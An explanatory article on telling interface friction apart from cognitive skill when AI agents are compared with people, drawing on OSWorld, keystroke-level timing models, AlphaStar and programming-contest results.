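# Separating Interface Friction from Cognitive Skill When Comparing AI Agents with People

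## What is interface friction, and how does it differ from cognitive skill?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing a document or booking a flight. Researchers often compare agents with people by giving both the same tasks, but the two rarely do them in the same way. An agent may read the software as text where a person looks at a screen, send commands where a person clicks, or lack an account that a person has. A score on a computer task reflects both interface friction and cognitive skill. *Interface friction* is the success or time an agent or a person loses because of how they must see a task, act on it or gain access to it. *Cognitive skill* is the ability to understand a goal, plan, keep track of constraints, infer what is not in view and check the result.

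One task in OSWorld, a widely used set of computer tasks for testing agents, illustrates the problem. The task is to fill every blank cell in a 120-cell spreadsheet range, B1:E30, with the value from the cell above. The sheet is already open in LibreOffice Calc, a free program similar to Excel. A person works down the columns with mouse and keyboard, copying values into the gaps. An agent can look up which file is open and write a few lines of Python to fill the blanks. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, notes that a human would not do the task this way, and that agents are not penalised for it because the evaluation checks only the final state.

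Suppose the agent finishes first and makes no mistakes. It has understood the instruction, including the slightly tricky point that when one blank is directly above another, the lower one takes the value just entered in the upper one. The person has to understand this too. But the agent's lead in time may come entirely from the script. Without the script, the agent would have to find and click dozens of small cells in a screenshot, and might well finish last.

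### Agents, harnesses and interfaces

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, which developers call the *harness* or scaffold, gives it instructions, describes the state of the computer, carries out the actions it chooses and often limits the number of steps. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent as the model and harness together, so a test of an agent tests both. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) adds the environment and the user or institution that delegates the task, and writes the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U). On their account, a result belongs to the whole combination, so changing the available commands can change the score even if the model stays the same.

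People mostly operate software through a *graphical user interface* (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons they control with a mouse and keyboard. An *application programming interface* (API) is a set of structured commands that one program uses to operate another, and a *command-line interface* (CLI) takes typed commands, usually in a terminal window. Agents can also use software through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard way of offering software functions to a model as tools. A *computer-use agent* uses the GUI, as a person does, working from screenshots with clicks and keystrokes.

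Even that route can differ from the person's. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave its agents a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. An *accessibility tree* is a text description of the elements on a screen, made for screen readers and other assistive software. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, lists four properties for each element: a name, a description, a role and a state. A ticked box might appear as a checkbox with the name "Wrap text" and the state "checked". The agents responded with Python code, such as an instruction to right-click at the point (300, 540). They could use a loop to repeat an action fifty times in a single step.

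*Grounding* means turning an intention, such as "press Save", into the right screen coordinates or interface element. People do it without noticing. In 2024, agents working from screenshots did it badly, and Xie and colleagues counted this among the main reasons the agents failed.

### Channel, design and access

Friction can come from the channel an agent or person uses to reach the software, the design of the interface within that channel, and *access conditions*, meaning the accounts, permissions, blocks and approval steps that determine what they may do.

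*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the channel with the task of adding a one-hour meeting to Google Calendar. Through the API, an agent can create the event with one call if the function exists and the agent has the credentials. Through the screen, it has to open the page, find the right day, fill in the fields and click the buttons, and a mistake at any step can make later steps fail. But an API offers only the operations its developers chose to expose. The *coverage* of an API or tool set is the share of the operations needed for a task that it makes available. When coverage is incomplete, an agent can fully understand a task and still have no command for it, even though a person could do it by clicking a button on the screen.

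Which channel is easier also depends on the model and the task. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) offered Qwen3-14B the same functions through MCP tools and through a command line. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated world, the model scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with the command line. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored higher with MCP (64.4) than with the command line (59.5). Because the model was the same throughout, none of these scores measures its reasoning alone.

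Interface differences that a person hardly notices can also affect agents. *Affora* (2026) built the same tasks in plain HTML and with eight libraries of ready-made interface components, and found systematic differences in how well agents completed them. Changing the visual style did little harm as long as the underlying labels and structure stayed intact. That result may not hold for an agent that works from raw pixels, because even the screenshot-reading agent in the study received a numbered list of possible targets.

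Access conditions can determine the outcome of a task before any skill is used. Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks involve Google Drive. The benchmark's home page, XLANG's *OSWorld*, lets testers set these up by hand or leave them out, and according to Epoch AI most leave them out because of technical difficulties with Google accounts. A person with their own account would barely notice this obstacle. Zhu and Cai make the general point that a model can reason well without having the authority to act, and that a weak model can hold broad credentials.

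### Competence and performance

Psychologists faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, because infants and animals cannot fill in questionnaires. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows that the past tense is "swam". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and argues that research comparing them with people has neglected it. In these terms, cognitive skill is a competence, and interface friction is one thing that can keep it from showing in performance.

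Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry that the toys will fall. They might know nothing of gravity, or they might just have poor control of their hands. To test infants without relying on hand control, researchers showed them a kind of puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated with no support. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. On this point, the gap between infants and adults had come from how the infants had to show what they knew.

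For the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, by contrast, the difference remained after researchers removed the constraint. Chimpanzees who grow up around people do not learn to speak, but this might be only because they lack the vocal tract for it, so researchers raised Nim in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Nobody could have predicted from the dropped toys or the missing speech which difference would remain.

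Firestone draws three rules for a "species-fair" comparison from work of this kind, with examples from image recognition. One is to put human-like limits on the machine. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When Elsayed and colleagues passed the images through a model of the human retina first, the changes that still caused this mistake also looked doglike to people at a brief glance. For the spreadsheet, this rule would mean taking away the script and slowing the pointer to the speed of a human hand.

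The reverse approach is to put machine-like limits on people. Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless patterns that networks had confidently labelled as things like crossword puzzles or armadillos, and made them choose from the networks' own labels. The labels had looked absurd, but people given only those choices agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Office workers under similar limits would see only a still screenshot and have to type the coordinates of every click, so few would finish the sheet quickly.

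Equal conditions are sometimes unfair, and in those cases Firestone recommends fitting the task to each participant. For example, people can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but they fail abruptly once the patch shrinks past a critical size. Networks seemed to get worse only gradually when tested on patches taken from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues used patches that suited the networks, the networks failed abruptly too. In the spreadsheet task, fitting the task to each participant means letting the person use the mouse and the agent use its script, and judging only whether the finished table is right.

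An agent might fail under the human-like limits but win easily with its script, so a tester has to decide which comparison fits the question. Giving everyone the same interface doesn't guarantee equal friction either. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) gave 30 tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to people and three AI models on the same web pages, and analysed 97 people and 150 model runs. On each trial, a model received a screenshot and returned a structured answer, such as a pair of coordinates. Separate software turned that answer into a click, whereas people had to move the mouse themselves.

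Some differences remain after this sort of scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people need six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million examples. Poor eyesight could not explain the result, and neither could a restricted choice of answers, since people and networks chose between the same two. Firestone accepts this result as a deep difference between people and networks of that design.

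### Where the line falls

Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that when a language model fails a test, researchers are too quick to conclude that it lacks the skill being tested. Some other demand of the test may have caused the failure, and they call overlooking this possibility *auxiliary oversight*. In one comparison on sentences with deeply nested clauses, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

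Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for dismissing a model's success because the model did not reach it the way a person would. A model that adds numbers by a general method of its own can still add. By the same reasoning, the spreadsheet script is a legitimate solution. An agent that writes it has shown that it can fill in a table, and probably much larger ones. It has not shown that it can operate a spreadsheet program by hand, but that counts against it only in a test of that skill.

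The two philosophers also propose that a demand is auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the skill under test. This criterion works well in extreme cases, such as hitting a button a few millimetres wide, which has nothing to do with understanding a sales table. Much of what an agent does at a screen is harder to classify. To find a control, it has to guess what the designers called it and which menu they would have put it in. To use an unfamiliar program, it has to form ideas about how the program works and try them out. Both tasks require inference and planning, which are what cognitive skill consists of. Xie and colleagues listed poor grounding and a lack of "operational knowledge" among the main causes of failure, and the second is much less obviously mere friction than the first.

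People have the same trouble. A columnist in the Journal of Accountancy has seen many people fill blank cells in Excel by copying one stretch at a time, although Excel has a quick way to fill them all. It is hard to say how much of their lost time is due to the interface and how much to not knowing it.

The line between friction and skill must therefore depend on the purpose of the comparison. An employer who wants to know whether an agent can take over a job on the company's existing software should count trouble with menus, and even with the mouse, as part of the result. For someone who wants to know whether the agent can reason about accounts, the same trouble is friction. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests how agents respond when the state of their environment changes, gives them structured text and a list of screen elements so that the test relies less on seeing and pointing. This may produce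 higher scores than working from pixels would. The set-up may also lower scores, because the agent starts each step without a memory of the conversation so far.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 21.1% require a specific output format, which can be hard for a model to produce. It recommends testing skills like formatting separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting error is not counted as a reasoning error. For the spreadsheet, testers could similarly run a separate check of whether an agent can click a cell when told which one to click.

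The interface can make an agent look better or worse than its grasp of the task deserves. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on several operating systems, describes people as robust to small variations in an interface and to unexpected dialog boxes, but sometimes slower at repetitive data entry. Agents can be efficient on visually simple screens but brittle on dense ones. An agent that has to fill the spreadsheet by clicking on a crowded screen will look worse than it should. A step limit can add to this effect, since the 15 steps that Xie and colleagues allowed are ample for a script but may be too few for an agent that fills one cell at a time. An agent that may write a script will look better than it should if the tester times it against a person with a mouse, because the person spends much of the time copying.

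The interface can also favour people. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), people chose through a graphical interface that did not let them select an unavailable option. The models answered in text, so they could name an unavailable option or give a malformed answer, and they had to check for themselves that their choices were valid. The paper therefore does not treat the rate of invalid choices as a direct cognitive comparison.

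## How much of a person's time at a computer goes to operating it?

A person who fills the spreadsheet by hand spends part of the time deciding what belongs in each cell and the rest pointing, clicking and pressing keys. Psychologists have been able to estimate the second part since the early 1980s. The method works well for people who know their software and make no mistakes. For everyone else, researchers have had to rely on user tests and diaries of what went wrong.

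### Adding up keystrokes

The *keystroke-level model* is a formula that predicts how long a task takes from a list of the actions it requires. In *The Keystroke-Level Model* (1983), Card, Moran and Newell begin by splitting the time for a small piece of work, such as correcting one word, into two parts:

T(task) = T(acquire) + T(execute)

Acquiring a task means understanding it and choosing a method. Executing it means carrying out the method on the computer, and the formula covers only this part. An analyst writes down every action in the method, looks up a standard time for each and adds the times up:

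T(execute) = T(K) + T(P) + T(H) + T(D) + T(M) + T(R)

The letters stand for six types of action, or *operators*:

| Operator | Action | Standard time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| K | Press a key or button | 0.28 for an average office typist who is not a secretary (range 0.08 to 1.20) |
| P | Point at a target with the mouse | 1.1 |
| H | Move the hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 |
| D | Draw straight lines with the mouse | Depends on their number and length |
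| M | Prepare mentally | 1.35 |
| R | Wait for the computer | Depends on the system |

A mouse click counts as a quick keystroke of 0.2 seconds, and a shortcut that uses the Control key counts as two keystrokes. Deciding where people pause to think is harder. Card, Moran and Newell assume that people prepare for one familiar chunk of actions at a time. Their rules place an M, which stands for a pause to think, before each command but not between pointing at something and clicking on it, because the person has already decided to click.

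They compared the predictions with 1,280 observations of 28 people using 10 systems, and the typical error was 21%. This understates the formula's error a little, because they had estimated the 1.35 seconds from the same experiment. But the formula reproduced large differences between programs. Four small edits took 60.1 seconds in POET, an editor in which people typed commands to find and change text, against a prediction of 59.8 seconds. The edits took 27.6 seconds in BRAVO, which displayed the full page and had a mouse, against a prediction of 26.9 seconds. Because the edits were the same, the extra half-minute in POET was almost entirely interface friction.

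The formula leaves out the extra time people needed to acquire each edit in BRAVO. They took 4.0 seconds, against 1.8 seconds in the older editors, because they had to find the place on the screen as well as on the marked-up manuscript. Card, Moran and Newell treat acquisition as independent of the interface, but the interface evidently affected it here.

The 1.1 seconds for pointing is an average. Small and distant targets take longer, according to a rule that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954. MacKenzie (2003), in *Motor Behaviour Models for Human-Computer Interaction*, gives a revised form of *Fitts's law*:

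MT = a + b × log₂(A/W + 1)

MT is the movement time, A the distance to the target and W its width. Researchers measure the constants a and b for each device. The logarithm is the *index of difficulty*, in bits. Fitts originally used log₂(2A/W). A target 10 pixels wide and 160 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(17), or 4.09 bits. In MacKenzie's example data, people needed 0.98 seconds to reach such a target with one pointing device and 2.35 seconds with another.

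*Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys* (Card, English and Burr, 1977) found that the mouse was the fastest and most accurate of four devices for selecting text. Fitts's law, which predicts pointing time from a target's distance and size, accounted for the variation in the mouse's pointing times. Those times range only from about 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, so a single average is good enough for most purposes. Distance adds no time for an agent that only has to return coordinates.

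### Forty blank cells

Suppose that 40 of the 120 cells in the spreadsheet are blank. A skilled person works down each column, points at a blank cell, clicks on it, prepares for the next command and presses a two-key fill-down shortcut with the other hand. For each cell this comes to:

P + click + M + 2K = 1.1 + 0.2 + 1.35 + (2 × 0.28) = 3.21 seconds

Forty cells take 128 seconds. Pointing, clicking and pressing keys account for 74 of those seconds and mental preparation for the other 54. If the person has to move a hand from the mouse to the keyboard and back for the shortcut, the total rises to 160 seconds.

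Repetition would reduce the time. Card, Moran and Newell had one experienced user make the same complicated edit to a sentence 1,100 times. The formula predicted 24.1 seconds, and her first error-free trial, the seventh, was within 2% of that. By trial 527 her mental time had fallen to 35% of the prediction. The same reduction would cut the spreadsheet time to about 93 seconds, but 40 cells don't provide that much practice.

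The agent's script is about eight lines of Python, or roughly 200 characters. At 0.28 seconds a key, a person would need 56 seconds to type it. The 1983 figures also include a slower rate for typing complex codes, 0.75 seconds a key, at which the script would take 150 seconds. Code probably falls between the two, and pauses between lines would add a few seconds. On a sheet this small, typing the script would save a person a minute at best and may save nothing. With 400 blanks, the clicking would take 21 minutes, while the script would stay the same length. An agent produces the script without pressing any keys, so the script is worthwhile for it even on a small sheet.

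Neither estimate includes the time needed to think of the method, because the analyst has to supply the method. Someone who knows how to select all the blanks and fill them together needs only a few actions, however many blanks there are. Card, Moran and Newell expect experts to use the fastest method they know, but many Excel users don't know this one.

The share of time that goes to operating the computer also depends on how much thought the work takes. People need 2 to 3 seconds to take in an edit from a marked-up manuscript, but 5 to 30 seconds to think up each step of a routine design task. Carrying out either one rarely takes more than 20 seconds. Operating the computer can therefore take up most of a copy-editor's time but less than half of a designer's.

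### Unfamiliar software

People who are new to a program take much longer, even if their hands do exactly the same things. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, works through the example of dragging a file to the trash can on a Macintosh. The physical actions take 3.5 seconds for anyone. An experienced user adds two mental operators, one to start the task and one to find the file, for a total of 5.9 seconds. A new user also has to find the trash can, check that the file is selected, check that the trash can has lit up, check that it is bulging afterwards and find the original window again. That makes seven mental operators and a total of about 12 seconds. (Kieras prints 12.6, although the recommended 1.2 seconds per operator gives 11.9.)

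Even this new user knows that dragging a file to the trash deletes it. Someone who doesn't know the method has to look for it, and may open the wrong menus, try things that fail and undo them, so there is no fixed list of actions to add up. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes this difficulty in detail in terms of two gulfs.

The *gulf of execution* is the gap between what a person wants and the commands the software offers. For example, someone who wants to fill each blank cell with the value above it has to discover that the program has a command for this, called "fill down". The *gulf of evaluation* is the gap between what the software displays and what the person needs to know. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of someone controlling how fast a water tank fills. If the gauge shows the current level but not the rate, the person has to remember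 earlier readings and work out the rate.

Practice makes the gulfs easier to cross. A regular user of the text editor vi described thinking "delete that word" and typing "dw" automatically. Hutchins and colleagues point out that such a user has only learned to cross the gulf, which is as wide as before. The user's recorded time therefore includes almost none of the difficulty a newcomer would have with the same program. Anyone comparing an agent's time with a person's needs to know how well the person knew the software.

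*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the gulf of execution. In its experiment, people carried out tasks in complex visual interfaces with help from AI. They took 241.5 seconds on average when the help came from a chat assistant and 181.7 seconds, about a quarter less, when it appeared in the interface itself. People had help in both conditions, so those using chat probably spent a good part of the extra minute matching the assistant's advice to the controls on the screen.

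### Crashes, delays and pop-ups

The keystroke-level model also assumes that the computer works. Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023), in *Frustration*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They recruited people through a crowdwork website and asked them to use their computers as usual for an hour, logging anything that frustrated them and how much time they lost to it. A reminder appeared after ten minutes without an entry. The usable responses came from 234 people, who reported 185 incidents.

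The average loss was between 6.6 and 12.2 minutes, or 11% to 20% of the hour. The range is wide because 33 of the reported losses were longer than the one-hour session. Some participants had been unable to set the hours field to zero. For the lower figure, Hertzum and Hornbæk set the hours in these reports to zero and kept the minutes and seconds. For the upper figure, they counted each report as a full hour. Those 33 hours make up about 70% of the time lost in the upper estimate. The 130 reports they left unchanged add up to less than four minutes per person, or about 6% of the hour.

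The average also hides how uneven the losses were: 37% of the participants had no frustrating incident at all, and 56% had exactly one.

Poor performance caused 49% of the incidents, most often because a system was slow, froze or crashed. Another 36% were usability problems, including pop-ups, repeated logins, faulty mice and trouble finding things. The remaining 16% came from software that didn't do what the person needed. The time people lost was unrelated to how much they used computers or how skilled they thought they were, which makes sense if the usual problem is a crash. When people said whether an incident had happened to them before, it had in 84% of cases.

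Some of this time has little to do with the difference between people and agents. A frozen machine would delay an agent too, and two of the incidents were complaints that a game was too hard.

The figures are based on participants' own estimates of the time they lost. Participants may have left out some incidents, since each report meant extra work. Most were 20 to 39 years old and used computers for at least six hours a day. Hertzum and Hornbæk think their results are more likely to be too low than too high. That is plausible for the lower figure, but the upper one depends heavily on 33 doubtful reports.

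Earlier studies found much larger losses. In 2004, Ceaparu and colleagues reported that 111 people, many of them students, lost about 50% of their computer time to frustrating experiences. In 2006, Lazar and colleagues put the loss at 44% for 50 professionals, and in 2010 Hertzum found 27% among 21 students. Ceaparu and colleagues asked participants to report at least three frustrating experiences, which may have inflated their figure. Lazar and colleagues apparently had no such rule, so the rule can't fully explain the high losses. Half of the professionals' loss came from recovering work, which automatic saving may have reduced since.

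### Subtracting the interface from a completion time

Benchmarks often describe a task's length by how long it takes a person. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), for example, gives each task an estimated completion time for a skilled user. If researchers could subtract the time spent operating the computer, the rest would be a better measure of the thinking involved.

Motor actions are the easiest to subtract. Researchers can combine a log of clicks and keystrokes with the standard times to get the 74 seconds of hand movements for the 40 cells. They can also time delays, but should count only the part that holds the person up. If the computer takes two seconds to respond and the person spends 1.35 of them preparing for the next step, the delay adds only 0.65 seconds.

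*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) uses nearly the same operator times as in 1983 to compare setting up an engineering design through a GUI with setting it up by reviewing an AI agent's proposals. It excludes all time spent waiting for the agent and for the software that computes the design, so the results describe only how much work the person has to do. The design might still take longer to finish with the agent's help.

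To subtract breakdowns from completion times, someone has to record them during the task. Taking 11% to 20% off every time would be wrong because many people got through the hour without an incident. Observers could also mark time spent on side activities. According to *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026), people and agents usually pursue the same main goals, but people also look for help and close spare windows and tabs, steps that agents often skip.

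Reading and deciding are much harder to separate from the interface. The mental operator covers any routine pause of about a second, so it does not separate them. Kieras counts one operator each for remembering a file name, finding an icon, and checking a dialog box before clicking OK. Finding the icon is part of using the interface, but checking the dialog box may well require understanding the task. The operator does not cover longer problem-solving.

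Kieras suggests a way around this for comparing designs, called the *yellow pad heuristic*. The analyst imagines that the person has already worked out what to enter and written it on a pad beside the keyboard, so they only have to get it into the computer. For the spreadsheet, an experimenter could do this by giving people a list of the 40 missing values and timing them as they enter it. Subtracting that time from the time for the full task would give a rough figure for how long people spend working out the values, although copying from a list takes time too.

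In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the keystroke-level model to compare people and agents on 84 tasks in text-based terminal programs. They measured operation by counting key presses, which works the same way for both. Interpretation was harder to measure. For agents, they counted the tokens, or units of text, the model produced while reasoning. For people, they used the time from the first screen to the first submitted answer, which they acknowledge does not isolate cognitive effort.

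Tasks that needed more key presses from people tended to need more from agents too. The task rankings for interpretation also agreed, but less closely. Only six people took part, and their interpretation times included typing and any searching for the right key. Even without the typing, the remaining time would include both reasoning about the task and learning the program, so counting it all as reasoning would overstate the task's cognitive difficulty.

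## When agents beat people, how much of the win is a faster or more direct interface?

A person spends much of a computer task pointing, clicking and typing. An agent that skips those actions can finish first, or win a game, without making better decisions. Researchers debated this about video games before agents could do office work. Games provide unusually good evidence because the software records each side's commands.

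### AlphaStar's first matches

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command up to hundreds of units. Both players act at the same time, so a player who gives orders faster gets more done. Each player sees one part of the map at a time and moves a "camera" to look elsewhere. Areas that none of the player's units can see stay hidden.

In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the professionals Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) by five games to nil each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the program received a list of units and their properties directly from the game, rather than looking at a screen, and sent back commands. The list covered the whole map apart from the hidden areas, so AlphaStar never had to move the camera. Oriol Vinyals, one of its developers, said the team had relaxed the camera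 restriction mostly for computational reasons.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or the direct interface. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. DeepMind also trained a version that had to move the camera, and it was almost as strong on the company's internal rating scale.

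Many StarCraft players were not convinced. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft fan site, compared some of AlphaStar's play to that of bots that act at inhuman speed. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined the recorded commands to see what the players were doing when they were fastest.

In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions a minute over five seconds, and MaNa peaked at 615. But MaNa hit his peak early in the game, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar hit its peak in a battle, while steering units away from danger and picking off the weakest enemies. Korzekwa also played two games against the computer, one normally at 50 actions a minute and one with many pointless commands at 130, and the games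 went about equally well.

Action rates during combat are a better comparison. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found that players' action rates in combat mostly peaked between 200 and 350 a minute, and could not be confident that anyone had exceeded 450 useful actions a minute. One professional won with a peak of 215. In every win over MaNa, AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher, and it made no stray clicks.

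Korzekwa concludes that this advantage was large enough to affect the matches substantially. Its exact size is uncertain because Korzekwa, who is not an expert on the game, judged by eye which seconds counted as combat. But DeepMind's averages were clearly the wrong figures to rely on. The company later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

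The effect of the camera is harder to judge. AlphaStar used no actions to look around and could direct units in several places at once. In January 2019 MaNa beat a prototype that did have to move the camera, but he might have won even if it had seen the whole map. The prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten him, and earlier agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their practice games against those stronger agents. MaNa also found a mistake that the prototype kept repeating.

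### Playing under human limits

For its next test, DeepMind agreed on limits with professional players and the game's publisher. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. But according to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019), one such action could include selecting a unit, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. Camera moves also counted toward the limit.

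This version played anonymously online against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. Playing as Protoss, one of the game's three races, it averaged 187 effective actions a minute, compared with 165 for its opponents. Its fastest burst was 587, well below the human maximum of 1,814. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players on the European server.

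Under these limits, AlphaStar's Protoss rating was 6,275, slightly below TLO's rating of about 6,335. An earlier version without the limits had beaten him 5–0. The limits may account for some of the difference, but TLO had played that match with a race he does not normally use, and the new version had to handle four maps instead of one.

Vinyals and colleagues isolated the limits in experiments on agents that played only against other programs. With the camera, agents that had learned only by imitating people beat the game's strong built-in opponent in 87% of games. Without it, they won 96%. The researchers also trained agents under different action limits and rated them against a fixed set of opponents:

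| Action limit, relative to the normal one | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on how fast AlphaStar could act made almost no difference, and raising it made the agents worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents spent their training perfecting control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, TLO similarly said that before the limits, AlphaStar often favoured one type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack.

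The experiments show that AlphaStar didn't need extreme speed to be strong, but speed may still have mattered against MaNa, because a person has more trouble than another program answering 500 precise orders a minute. Unlike a person, AlphaStar still read a list of units instead of a picture under the limits, and it could select units anywhere on the map. TLO called the new conditions very fair, though he had advised the team and is an author of the paper. Vinyals and colleagues write that no notion of fairness in such matches is universally accepted.

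OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-a-side game Dota 2, raised the same issue over reaction time. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported that in June 2018 the program received all the information available to its side at once and reacted in 82.5 milliseconds on average. By August, The Register reported, OpenAI had slowed the program's reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds. That month the program lost both its games against top players at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament.

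The delay may not have caused the August loss. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the opponents were much stronger than in its previous matches and that a third party had chosen the line-ups. A later version beat the world champions in April 2019. With more training, that version won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost in August, according to OpenAI.

### Programming contests

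Programming contests depend much less on reaction time. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system had the same five hours as the students and sent its answers to an official judge.

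Under ICPC rules, each team of three students shared one computer and could bring a reference document but no electronic devices. OpenAI's staff described their entry in posts that Willison (2025) collected. The system received the problems in the same PDF as the students. GPT-5 and an experimental model wrote candidate solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. Both models could compile and run programs but had no internet access. The first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions.

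Three students sharing a computer can think about three problems at once, but only one of them can type at a time, while an AI model can write several solutions at once. If each solution is 3,000 characters long and each key takes 0.28 seconds, the keystroke-level model's rate for an average office typist, one solution takes 14 minutes to type and twelve take 168 of the 300 minutes available. Contest programmers probably type faster, but they also need the computer to test and correct their programs.

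Teams probably lost some time waiting for the keyboard, but the scoreboard suggests that this was not their main difficulty. According to ICPC (2025), the team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came eighth, solving nine problems, the last after 233 minutes. Of the three problems it did not solve, it submitted two failed attempts at one and nothing for the other two during the whole contest. It had more than an hour left on the computer after its last solution, so it more likely lacked a working idea than time to type, though it may have had an unfinished program. None of the teams in seventh to thirteenth place submitted anything for problem C, which no human team solved.

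ICPC's *Programming Environment* mentions that some earlier finals gave every student a separate workstation, which may allow another check. If teams solved many more problems in those years, that would suggest that sharing a computer matters more, although the problems change from year to year.

The amount of work behind each answer is a bigger unknown. One commenter on a post by jonathanirvings on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, asked how many solutions OpenAI's system had generated before choosing one. Another suggested that OpenAI had run a copy of the whole system for each problem, which would explain why several submissions arrived close together. Google's entry, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 problems in the same five hours, and The Decoder reports that it used multiple agents to generate and test solutions. Each student team had three people to work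 on all the problems.

A shared keyboard can't explain AI wins in programming contests in general, because entrants at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, compete alone. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 IOI, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The top contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

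Ginsburg also provides a rare measurement of how much repeated attempts help. On the 2025 problems, a smaller model scored 130 points before special training and 291 after it. It scored 468 when it also used a procedure that generates many different solutions, evaluates them and refines them. This procedure added slightly more points than the training did, and without it the model would have fallen short of the 438.3 points needed for gold.

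### Speed in ordinary computer work

In programming work outside contests, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has paid skilled professionals to do the same tasks as agents. It gives no exact figure for the speed difference because an agent's time depends heavily on which company runs the model and on the set-up.

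METR attributes the agents' lead largely to taking fewer actions. Agents can often write a program in one go where a person builds it in stages, and they need to look up fewer things. They also write code faster.

The people in these tests generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. Few other comparisons do this, though Hu and colleagues' small study of terminal programs is one. The agents' lead is therefore unlikely to come mainly from a different interface. Needing fewer look-ups reflects knowledge, and writing a working program at the first attempt is surely a skill. But the comparison leaves out tasks that the agents failed, perhaps after a long time. The people were also new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would probably take less time.

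On a graphical interface, agents have instead been slower than people. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed Agent S2, then a leading open-source computer-use agent, on 37 tasks from OSWorld. In one example they give, double-spacing two paragraphs takes a computer-use agent 12 minutes and should take a typical user less than 30 seconds.

At each step, Agent S2 takes a screenshot, uses a large model to plan and a smaller one to find the coordinates, acts, and then uses the large model to check the result. Planning and checking took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application. In the spreadsheet tasks, screenshots and actions together took 2.7%, and finding coordinates took 4.0%. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the agent sent the model a growing history of its actions.

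The person filling 40 blank cells, by contrast, spent 74 of the 128 seconds pointing, clicking and pressing keys. The interface accounts for more of the agent's time than the few per cent spent on such actions, because each click leads to another round of planning and checking, which is counted as model time. A script could fill the whole column after one round.

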